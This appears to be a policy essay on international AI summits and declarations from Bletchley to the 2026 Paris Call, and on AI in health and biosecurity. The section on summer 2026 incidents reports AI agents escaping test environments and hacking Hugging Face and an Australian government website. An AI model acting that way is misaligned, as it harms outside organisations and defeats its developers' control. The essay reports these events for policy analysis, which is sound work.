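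American and Chinese conduct in September 2026 supports this account. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Yet senior American and Chinese officials had met two days earlier and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Trump then hosted President Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, with AI on the agenda. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. The US was apparently willing to discuss AI with China despite rejecting global control of it.

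This argument is about how many governments are in the room, and the number of subjects matters only because a wider agenda attracts more governments. Ninety governments could say just as little at a summit solely on catastrophic risk, while five could say a good deal at a meeting on both biological weapons and new vaccines. A large summit can also hold a closed session, as Bletchley did on its second day.

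A smaller group doesn't guarantee agreement either. The UN Security Council has only fifteen members, but when it discussed AI and security that same week, the US still opposed a global regulator. Trump's government objects to international control itself, so changing who attends wouldn't remove the objection.

### Texts that everyone can sign

Every government that joins a negotiation may find some sentence it can't accept. If the host wants all of them to sign, it is safest to delete the sentence or make it vaguer. The New Delhi declaration, with 90 countries and no mention of catastrophic risk, looks like the result of this process.

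Observers disagreed about the value of the New Delhi text. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, criticised the outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has long warned about the loss of human control over AI, viewed it more favourably. The disagreement is partly about what to compare the text with. Compared with the promises from Seoul, New Delhi's voluntary tools commit companies to very little. But the US, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the text, and a government that has accepted even a weak text can be easier to bring back for the next negotiation.

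The desire for signatures can't fully explain why the Paris statement left out any warning about catastrophic harm, since China, India and Saudi Arabia had all endorsed such a warning at Bletchley. The US and the UK still didn't sign the Paris statement. Britain had wanted more on national security, so a stronger passage on risk might have gained its signature. French officials left the warning out for some other reason, perhaps because they wanted to talk about something more positive.

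A host can also avoid the problem by producing two texts, a general declaration for everyone and a stricter one for those willing to sign it. The hosts at Bletchley and Seoul both did something like this. The host must then accept that newspapers will print the shorter list of signatories next to the longer one.

### The complaint that Bletchley was too narrow

Many people who work on discrimination, labour rights and privacy made almost the opposite criticism. Two months before the first summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023). It argued that defining safety mainly by extreme risks would in practice leave every existing AI system outside international governance. Governments would spend their effort on speculative dangers and ignore harms that were already well documented.

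They divided the harms into four groups:

- **Accidents**, such as a self-driving car crash or a program that sorts job applications unfairly.
- **Misuse**, such as deliberate misinformation.
- **Supply chain harms**, which arise in making AI, such as poor working conditions and pollution.
- **Structural harms**, such as a few companies gaining too much economic power.

Davies and Birtwistle wanted AI safety to cover everyday failures as well as disasters, as safety rules for medicines, air travel and food do.

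They also doubted that "frontier AI" was a useful target. There was no agreed way to decide which models counted, and the answer changes as models improve. More importantly, they argued that risk depends on where people use a system, not just on how capable it is. A fairly old program that decides who receives disability payments can do more damage than a much more capable one that writes poems.

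The complaint was also about legitimacy. Someone fired by an algorithm could reasonably ask why ministers and AI executives alone should decide what "safety" means. Different groups suffer different harms. Fake pornographic videos mostly hurt women, and badly paid workers in poorer countries label much of the training data. Davies and Birtwistle thought that if these people were left out of the discussion, officials could overlook their problems or choose solutions that made them worse. They wanted trade unions, consumer groups and organisations from the global south to have a role in the summit.

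The declaration, as Computer Weekly quoted it, also mentions human rights, fairness and bias, but it did not assign anyone to work on them. Supporters of Bletchley can say that governments did not forget these problems, but a line about bias is not enough to cover discrimination if a line about antibiotics is not enough to cover medicine.

A better answer is that a forum may specialise. Data protection authorities, labour inspectors and courts already deal with some present harms, though often badly, whereas in 2023 hardly any international body dealt with frontier models. Specialising is easier to defend if somebody else is doing the other work, but Davies and Birtwistle had reason to doubt that anyone was, given how few AI laws existed at the time.

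Davies and Birtwistle's argument supports covering more risks, which is different from adding benefits. A worker who has lost her job to a faulty algorithm needs an inspector, a right of appeal and perhaps a lawyer, and a session on AI for crop yields doesn't help her. Davies and Birtwistle also wanted to hold leading developers more accountable and turn voluntary promises into law, both of which a host seeking investment would find awkward. A summit that replaces catastrophic risk with an exhibition of new products therefore satisfies neither those who want to focus on catastrophic risk nor those who want to cover more risks.

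The two agendas do overlap on one issue, access to AI. Davies and Birtwistle count unequal access among the structural harms, and they call for better access to models and data, and for international work on public institutions for socially useful AI. A plan to share computing power with poorer countries could therefore count as work on structural harms, but much of the rest of the benefits agenda, such as export promotion, could not.

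A wider risk agenda also takes up leaders' time, though probably less than adding benefits would, because different risks call for some of the same tools. Davies and Birtwistle stressed that testing before release, accountability for developers and public involvement help with many kinds of risk at once. A rule that gives outside experts access to an unreleased model lets them check it for bias and for the ability to plan a cyberattack, but does little for a clinic that can't afford the model.

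### The incidents of summer 2026

In 2023, the case for taking loss of control seriously rested mostly on theory and laboratory tests, but by September 2026 AI systems had hacked real organisations. OpenAI said in July that its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had also broken into other organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times. The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then said an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read files that were not public.

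None of this was a catastrophe, but the agents acted on other people's computers in ways their developers had not intended, which is what governments at Bletchley had meant by a failure of control. In Davies and Birtwistle's terms, these were accidents that were no longer speculative.

The warnings also became more alarming. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent. These are personal judgements, and other experts would give very different ones. But a prime minister who reads them in the same month as the news about the hacking will probably ask an official for advice. Days later, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development.

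### The Call for Control

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement on 21 September, while leaders were gathering in New York for the UN General Assembly. The full text appears in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It refers directly to AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The leaders made three requests:

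1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for qualified outside evaluators.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of ability.

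The first request is odd because a company can't make testing mandatory for its competitors; only legislatures can. The governments that signed could pass such laws in their own countries, but the text doesn't commit them to doing so. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement isn't binding, creates no agency and doesn't specify the thresholds.

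The Finnish president's page lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The next day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The Finnish list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore. The United Arab Emirates, which will host the summit in 2028, also signed, but Switzerland, the 2027 host, was not among the first signatories.

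Nor were the US, China, the UK, France or India. ChannelNews warned against reading this as opposition in principle, since some governments may have wanted to start their own initiative (*Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale*, 2026). The British prime minister said he preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which the UK will chair in 2027. France produced its own text seven weeks later.

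Matthias Spielkamp, the head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the aim but thought the leaders had misunderstood the problem. He thought governments were losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the US could already use existing European legislation and laws against hacking. He expected the irresponsible behaviour to stop quickly if executives faced prison or their firms faced fines in the billions. He may be optimistic about how fast courts work, but the leaders' statement doesn't prevent governments from doing what he suggests while an agreement is negotiated.

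### The Security Council meeting

France convened the UN Security Council on 23 September to discuss AI and international security. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told members about the threats of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

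Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common testing standards and systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. Altman asked for standards too, and for secure channels through which governments and critical infrastructure operators could warn each other about new vulnerabilities. He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe.

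Industries rarely ask for rules, and large firms can sometimes gain from requirements that small competitors can't afford. But many of these proposals would also expose OpenAI and Anthropic to more outside scrutiny.

The governments disagreed more. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, a White House science and technology adviser, told the council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". He wanted the UN to help countries share good practice and build their own expertise, and he opposed a global regulatory body. France asked for an international framework, and Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency.

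Benefits came up even at a meeting about security. Amodei mentioned an Anthropic discovery that he thought might lead to a new method of gene editing. Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the council that his company had used AI to defend itself against OpenAI's agents. It had relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Restrictions meant to keep people safe had therefore hindered a victim's defence, which a discussion of danger alone could easily have missed.

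### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Macron gathered about fifty participants in Paris and by video to discuss the safety of the most advanced models. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK, as well as the US Treasury secretary and representatives of the UN and the OECD. Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Arthur Mensch of Mistral also took part.

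The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories made commitments in three areas:

- **Evaluation.** Governments, developers and researchers will establish a common framework for assessing frontier models. Evaluators will pay special attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, and to loss of control. The signatories will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
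- **Responsibility.** Developers will disclose the known abilities, limits and risks of their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and have a way to shut them down. Policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.
- **Information.** The signatories will improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents and study a special mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

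The public repository may be the most useful of these. Each company now describes its tests in its own way, so a health ministry can't easily tell which of two models gives more help to someone who wants to make a pathogen. A standard format would let the ministry compare them. But someone will have to maintain the repository, and companies may disagree about which results are too sensitive to publish.

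The first six states to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had already signed the Call for Control. A Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which cites the Canadian prime minister's office, also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society and research organisations joined them, including Miailhe's AI Safety Connect. Global News counted Japan, which attended the meeting, among the first endorsers, but Japan is not on A Haber's list.

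The text stayed open for signature, and reports later in November put the total at 17 states and 10 developers. That was almost three times as many states as on the first day, but no more developers. The Canadian technology publication BetaKit noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed at the launch. Amazon and xAI, which signed the Seoul commitments, were not on the first list either.

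Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of his country's AI Security Institute. His government linked cooperation on risk to the treatment of cancer and dementia, which suggests Britain will want both AI's risks and its medical uses on the agenda when it chairs the G20.

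The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens with benefits. In the first paragraph, the signatories say they want AI to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", and they describe reliable systems as drivers of economic, scientific and social progress. They later credit earlier work such as the Seoul commitments, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control. The list omits the 2025 Paris summit, which Macron had also hosted, and the New Delhi summit.

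Critics doubt that the promises will hold. Libnanews pointed out that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents, but that such an agreement would never work without regulators to follow it up. Mistral's record gives some support to this view, since the company missed the Seoul deadline and has now signed a second set of voluntary promises.

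### Breadth and depth

The New Delhi declaration has far more signatories than either autumn text but requires less on risk. Political scientists describe this as a trade-off between breadth (how many parties join an agreement) and depth (how far it requires them to change what they do). Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, measured depth against what governments would have done without an agreement. They argued that high compliance may only mean that an agreement required little. A deep agreement gives members more reason to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement.

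By this measure, the Seoul commitments were shallow for Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had safety policies, and perhaps deeper for Naver and Cohere, which did not.

An agreement among fewer governments can produce more inspections in total. Suppose five governments would accept at most 8, 7, 6, 3 and 1 outside inspections of their AI laboratories each year, and that everyone who signs must accept the same number. If all five have to sign, they can agree on only 1 each, or 5 in total. If only the three most willing governments sign, they can agree on 6 each, or 18 in total. Adding the fourth lowers that to 3 each, or 12 in total.

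But if the most reluctant government were home to most of the frontier laboratories, the 18 inspections would take place mainly in countries with little to inspect. The autumn texts have this weakness, because neither the US nor China signed them at the launch. The Paris Call partly makes up for it because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed and can give evaluators access themselves, but no Chinese developer was among the first ten to sign.

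Downs, Rocke and Barsoom later argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that a group can achieve deeper cooperation if it begins with the states that want it most and admits others later, instead of including everyone from the start. Latecomers then have to join on terms the early members have set. The Paris Call has begun this way, with six states and then 17. The theory predicts deeper cooperation only if the terms are demanding and the early members refuse to relax them when a large country asks to join.

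| | New Delhi Declaration | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2026 | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Who endorsed it | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | At launch, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | At launch, 6 states, 10 companies and 4 other organisations; later 17 states |
| US and China | Both | Neither at launch | Neither at launch |
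| Severe risks | None; a section on security | AI systems that evade safeguards and break into others | Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control |
| Benefits | Most of the text | An opening line, and a warning about unequal access | The opening paragraph |
| Main request on risk | Voluntary tools and industry measures | Testing, shared incident reports and a possible UN institution | Independent evaluation, a public repository, early warnings and ways to shut models down |

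The two autumn texts are clearly more specific about severe risks, but they may not require companies to change much more. OpenAI and Anthropic already let some outsiders test their models, so a promise to continue would change nothing. This will be easier to judge once it is clear whether the repository exists and whether a company has published a result it would rather have kept quiet.

### Why the comparison can't settle the question

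Governments wrote stronger texts on risk when they dropped most other subjects, but too many other things differed to conclude that the narrower agenda was the reason. The hacking incidents became public between New Delhi and the Call for Control, and they might have led any summit that autumn to warn about loss of control, however broad its agenda. India, Finland, Norway and France have different interests. The members also differed, since the autumn texts attracted governments that already agreed with them, while India wanted a declaration that almost everyone could accept.

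Macron's two Paris meetings make a slightly better comparison because the host was the same. In February 2025, he presided over a broad summit whose statement left out catastrophic risk, and in November 2026 over a narrow meeting that dealt with it at length. The second meeting shows that France can take the subject seriously. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the agenda from the effect of the 21 months in between, when AI systems became far more capable and some broke into other people's computers.

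The Bletchley and Seoul summits were six months apart, and Britain helped run both. From the first to the second, the agenda grew from one main subject to three, and the promises on risk became more detailed, with named companies and a deadline. China endorsed the Bletchley declaration but neither of the government texts in Seoul. Two summits are a very small sample, and Seoul could build on Bletchley's work. Still, on this evidence, a moderately broad agenda doesn't have to weaken the work on risk, provided that someone gives that work an owner and a deadline before the agenda expands.

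## What can a forum do for medicine and science, and where do those gains meet the risks?

Speakers bring up medicine even at summits about AI's risks. When Guterres opened the Bridgetown meeting in November 2026, he said that AI could strengthen health systems and speed up scientific discovery, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He may well be right, but hospitals, companies and laboratories already work on this without a summit. A forum therefore deserves credit only for gains that would otherwise have come later, reached fewer people or never happened.

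People already ask whether safety promises, such as those made in Seoul, led to anything that would not have happened anyway. It is just as reasonable to ask whether the sponsor of a medical project would have paid for it without the forum.

### Projects that don't need a summit

In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a pilot programme that aims to reach 1,000 primary health clinics in Africa by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. OpenAI says the two sponsors are committing $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, which works out at $50,000 per clinic. It estimates that sub-Saharan Africa is short of about 5.6 million health workers. Fortune (2026) reported that the sponsors are dealing directly with African leaders and that Bill Gates announced the plan on his own website. The target counts clinics, so the sponsors could reach it without showing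 that patients were better off.

Much larger sums are also available without a forum. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* describes a programme that includes work on Alzheimer's disease and on the harms of more capable AI. Drug companies have their own reason to look for a dementia treatment, because millions of people in rich countries would want one. When the British government spoke about AI's benefits in November, it named cancer and dementia, two diseases that already attract a great deal of private money. A declaration that looks forward to cures for them probably won't speed up the search.

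### Where governments have to cooperate

Health data is a better subject for a forum. A medical model may do badly on patients who differ from those whose records it was trained on. Alain Labrique of the World Health Organization (WHO) told the AI for Good summit in July 2026 that poorer countries often import models trained on the populations of rich ones. Another speaker, Alireza Haghighi of Harvard, said that about 90 per cent of the world's genomic data comes from people of European descent. Health Policy Watch's *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines* reports both remarks.

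A company can buy records from a chain of hospitals, but it can't get ten health ministries to describe the same illness in the same way or change the laws that keep records inside a country. WHO maintains shared classifications of diseases and treatments that make some of this possible. They help with federated learning, for example, in which a model learns from each hospital's records while the records stay where they are. Only governments can finish this slow work, and a summit could give them a deadline.

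Governments could also accept one another's evidence that a medical tool works. Ricardo Baptista Leite runs HealthAI, a Geneva nonprofit that helps governments regulate medical AI. He told Health Policy Watch that smaller firms "don't stand a chance" if every country has different rules.

Suppose a start-up has a program that reads chest X-rays, and approval costs $200,000 in each of ten small countries. It expects to earn only $150,000 in each, so it sells the program in none of them. If the ten regulators shared one $200,000 assessment and each added a $30,000 check on local patients, approval in all ten countries would cost $500,000. The start-up would earn $1.5 million, and all ten countries would get the program. The local checks have to stay because a program that works in Lyon may fail in Lusaka. No company can arrange a shared assessment for itself, and a regulator that offers to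 share its assessments gains little until others do the same.

HealthAI is building a network of regulators that could do this kind of work. Zambia, the Philippines and Brazil joined recently. The United States and China are not formal members, though Leite says they take part in wider discussions. The network is also developing a system for regulators to warn each other when a medical tool starts making dangerous mistakes.

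The case for joint action on computing power is a little weaker. Anyone with money can rent time on AI chips, so researchers in poor countries mainly lack money. Governments could pool funds and agree on how to share the machines, but the regional scheme that participants discussed in Bridgetown is still a proposal.

Some diseases mainly affect people who can't pay for treatment. According to John Fairhurst of the Global Fund, which finances work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, health services miss 3.6 to 4 million people with tuberculosis each year, and those people infect others. The Global Fund and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, are working on a tool that analyzes the sound of a cough to estimate whether the patient has tuberculosis, and it could run over basic mobile networks. Even if the tool works, somebody has to buy it for clinics that charge their patients almost nothing.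 A group of governments could give developers a reason to finish such a tool by promising to buy a set quantity of any that met an agreed standard of accuracy.

Countries can also arrange these things at health meetings. Soon after AI for Good, WHO's European office gathered 37 countries in Lisbon to work on the governance of AI in health, and a health minister may get more done at a meeting like that than at an AI summit. An AI summit adds most when a decision also needs people who rarely attend health conferences, such as AI developers, finance ministers and security officials.

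### What the announced projects have delivered

The most promising medical project from the New Delhi summit is Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), which will pay for independent evaluations of medical AI tools in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation are giving $60 million over three years. According to Citizen Digital's *APHRC joins Ksh.7.7B global initiative to strengthen AI in health across Africa*, they launched it at the summit on 20 February 2026. The African Population and Health Research Center and the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL) are running it.

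Wellcome's *EVAH* explains that there is little evidence about how well these tools work in practice, so health services can't tell which to adopt. The first round covers tools that help front-line health workers with tasks such as diagnosis and deciding whom to refer to a hospital. Researchers may use randomised trials, cost studies, and interviews with the people who use the tools. The findings will be free for anyone to read.

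The call offers two sizes of grant, according to a notice from CSDE, a University of Washington research centre. Projects on how a tool performs in everyday use can receive up to $1 million for 3 to 12 months. Projects that measure its effect on patients' health can receive up to $3 million for 12 to 24 months. The total budget would fund twenty studies at $3 million each.

Applications closed on 1 April 2026. In early May, when the project was ten weeks old, J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH) initiative* named no grants or findings. Some of the shorter studies may finish before the Geneva summit in June 2027, but a two-year trial that began this autumn would end after the 2028 summit.

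EVAH has named sponsors, a budget and an end date, which is more than most of the summit's official texts offered. But the three foundations could have launched it without the summit, which gave them an audience and perhaps a February deadline. The next summit could do more. Digital Watch's *Transforming Health Systems with AI From Lab to Last Mile* reports that the session where the funders presented the project ended with a hope that the next summit would include honest talk about what works and what doesn't. The Swiss organisers could schedule a two-hour session in which the researchers have to present their failures too.

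India's government also used the summit to launch two national projects, according to New Kerala (2026). SAHI is a guidance framework for AI in Indian healthcare. BODH is a platform where developers can test a model on health data without anyone handing over the data. BODH could be useful well beyond India if other countries built platforms that ran the same tests, because a developer could then compare a model's accuracy in Delhi and Dhaka. No published budget, number of users or measured result could be found for either project. India's government could have launched both without the ninety other governments at the summit.

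One of SAHI's principles, according to BIVDA's *Takeaways from the AI Impact Summit 2026*, is that responsible innovation should put overall benefit ahead of restraint by default. That rule is easier to defend for a program that schedules appointments than for one that helps design viruses, and a country's health ministry and its security services could easily disagree about where it should apply.

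The UN's own effort is older, dating from July 2023, when WHO, the ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization announced a Global Initiative on AI for Health at AI for Good. Nearly 400 people from 42 countries attended its first meeting in Riyadh that autumn, 42 per cent of them online, according to ITU's *Preliminary Report of the 1st Workshop and Meeting*. A second meeting followed in Singapore in March 2025. WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* describes guidance, standards and plans for pooled investment, but does not report a budget, the number of clinics or any effect on patients.

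At AI for Good in 2026, the same three agencies published non-binding guidelines for developers of medical AI. The guidelines recommend, for instance, that a developer keep exclusive rights in rich countries while licensing the same program to a manufacturer in a poorer one. They should help small teams most, because large companies already have lawyers who know this.

| Project | Sponsors | Money | Where and when | Users | Measured results |
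|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAH | Wellcome, Gates Foundation, Novo Nordisk Foundation | $60 million over three years | New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Clinics in Africa and Asia; none named by early May 2026 | None listed by early May 2026 |
| SAHI and BODH | Indian government | None found | New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Indian health services and developers; no count found | None found |
| Global Initiative on AI for Health | WHO, ITU, World Intellectual Property Organization | None found | AI for Good, July 2023 | Nearly 400 people at the first meeting; no count of clinics | None found |
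| Tuberculosis cough tool | Global Fund, Google.org | None found | Shown at AI for Good, July 2026 | Still in pilot; no count found | None found |

The Paris summit's foundation, Current AI, might have filled some of this gap. The MacArthur Foundation listed healthcare among the fields in which Current AI would open up data. But none of Current AI's first grants, as The Next Web describes them, was for a health dataset.

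### Speeches and results

Conference speakers tend to exaggerate claims about cures. Health Policy Watch wrote in its report on AI for Good that AI-assisted blood tests can now detect several cancers at stage one, when survival reaches up to 92 per cent. That figure is the survival rate for people whose cancer is found early, and it doesn't measure how many lives the tests save.

Suppose a man has a slow cancer that will kill him at 70 whatever his doctors do. If they find it when he is 67, he dies within five years of the diagnosis. If a blood test finds it when he is 63, he counts as a five-year survivor, although he still dies at 70. The survival rate has improved, but he has lived no longer and has worried for four more years. To learn whether the test helps, researchers have to offer it to one large group of people and not to another, and then count the deaths in both.

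Laboratory science has produced firmer results, though they are still far from use in hospitals. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that AI had composed complete working genomes, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The researchers used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, that produce DNA sequences much as a chatbot produces sentences. Sixteen of the designs became working bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and killed *E. coli*.

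Doctors hope to use bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria, against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. But a bacteriophage that works in a laboratory may do nothing in a patient, whose immune system might destroy it first. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* mentions a Californian laboratory that claims to have given an AI-made bacteriophage to a patient. Even if the claim is true, one case can't show that a treatment works, because the patient might have recovered without it.

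The same kind of experiment worries people who work on security. *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast from the American research organisation RAND, introduced the design of new bacteriophages as "another powerful warning sign". These viruses don't infect people, but the concern is that someone could use similar methods to design one that does.

### Biology, where one skill serves both purposes

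Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the information that goes into a biological weapon "is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine". An AI model's skill with such information is a dual-use capability. A developer can't remove only the dangerous part, because a researcher who wants to block an infection has to understand how the infection works.

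Researchers can test how much current AI would help someone with bad intentions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

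Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. The true success rate with AI could plausibly be anything from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

The AI group did look slightly better on partial progress. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the group without AI. In one basic task, growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range included no benefit. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

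The trial tested models from mid-2025, now more than a year old, so the reasons for the poor results matter more than the percentages. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Many people had assumed that beginners fail because they lack practical skill, which is hard to learn from a screen. A newer model may make fewer mistakes, but it won't improve anyone's manual skill. How much more dangerous a newer model makes a beginner therefore depends partly on whether wrong advice or lack of skill was the bigger obstacle, which the trial didn't measure.

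The trial also tested only beginners. A trained biologist may get much more help from the same model, for beneficial or harmful work. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that a serious biological incident was possible within the next year. The trial gives some reason to doubt that a complete novice would cause one, but little evidence about a hostile government.

This trial also tested a benefit, though people seldom mention it. A university in a poor country might hope that AI could replace the laboratory instructor it can't afford. Its students would be much like the people in the trial and would get roughly the same modest help. Anyone who cites the result to show that AI is no danger in biology should also be cautious about promising that it will train a new generation of scientists.

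### Who gets to use the strongest models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already restrict some advanced abilities to users they have vetted. Vetted access is probably the best compromise available, since the alternatives are to refuse everyone or to trust everyone. It still wrongly rejects some users and wrongly approves others.

Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a model with advanced skill in biology, and five of them want to cause harm. A strict check stops four of the five but also wrongly refuses about 500 honest researchers, or 5 per cent. A looser check stops three of the five and wrongly refuses only 100 researchers. The choice depends on how much harm one more malicious user could do and what 400 more researchers might discover. A security official can estimate the harm and a health official can estimate the benefit of the research, so neither can sensibly decide alone.

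The 500 would not be a random selection. A company in San Francisco can easily confirm that someone works at Oxford, but it knows much less about a small institute in Kampala, whose staff may have fewer publications and no safety committee to sign a form. A check based on reputation would therefore shut out many people who study diseases that rich countries neglect. A forum could help by asking each government to name a body that will vouch for its researchers, and asking companies to accept that body's word or explain why they won't.

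Rich countries can manage without a forum here. In October 2026, the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The British announcement, published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Great Britain*, lists £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share is mostly credits for using their models, which cost them less than the same sum in cash. They have also promised the lab trusted access to their models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports a separate £65 million grant for countermeasures against pathogens. Britain negotiated all this by itself, but Sierra Leone, which has more reason than most countries to want better Ebola treatments, would struggle to get the same terms.

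Vetting also has a gap, because some of the specialised models that design proteins or genomes are small enough for a skilled person to adapt with the right data and fairly modest computers. Controls on the big companies' chatbots don't cover these models. Hindustan Times reports that RAND therefore recommends several layers of protection: limits on access, checks on the materials people buy, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response.

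Checks on materials may be the safety measure that does the least damage to research, including medicine. Someone who designs a dangerous sequence on a computer still has to turn it into real DNA, and usually orders it from a company. A legitimate scientist can ask a model whatever she likes and faces a check only when she orders something suspicious. The US recently introduced new rules on DNA orders, but a buyer can order from a country with no rules, so governments need to act together.

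The security risk of sharing data also depends on the kind of data. A collection of chest X-rays from twenty countries would help no one build a weapon, so there is little security reason to delay sharing it. Detailed data on what makes a virus spread might help someone do so. A pledge to "open up health data" covers both, so its drafters should say which kind they mean.

Some decisions that seem to be only about safety would also affect patients. At the Bridgetown summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted her country's purchase of any AI system to include the right to switch it off, according to Berliner Zeitung. A small state has good reason to ask for this, but if hospitals use the system to read scans, somebody has to decide beforehand how doctors will manage if the government turns it off. In a video message to the summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept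 the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. A clinic could then lose a useful tool because its maker hadn't accepted them.

Better testing usually helps both the people working on AI's benefits and those working on its risks. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said in Bridgetown that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A team that can test a model in Haitian Creole can check whether it gives a mother the right dose of medicine for her child and whether its safeguards still work when someone asks for something dangerous.

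### Health and security officials in one room

It is unclear whether any AI summit has put health and security officials in the same session to settle questions like these. The New Delhi summit had sessions on health, and drug discovery was a popular topic, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). That report also mentions fears about new pathogens, but the summit's declaration has only a brief section on security.

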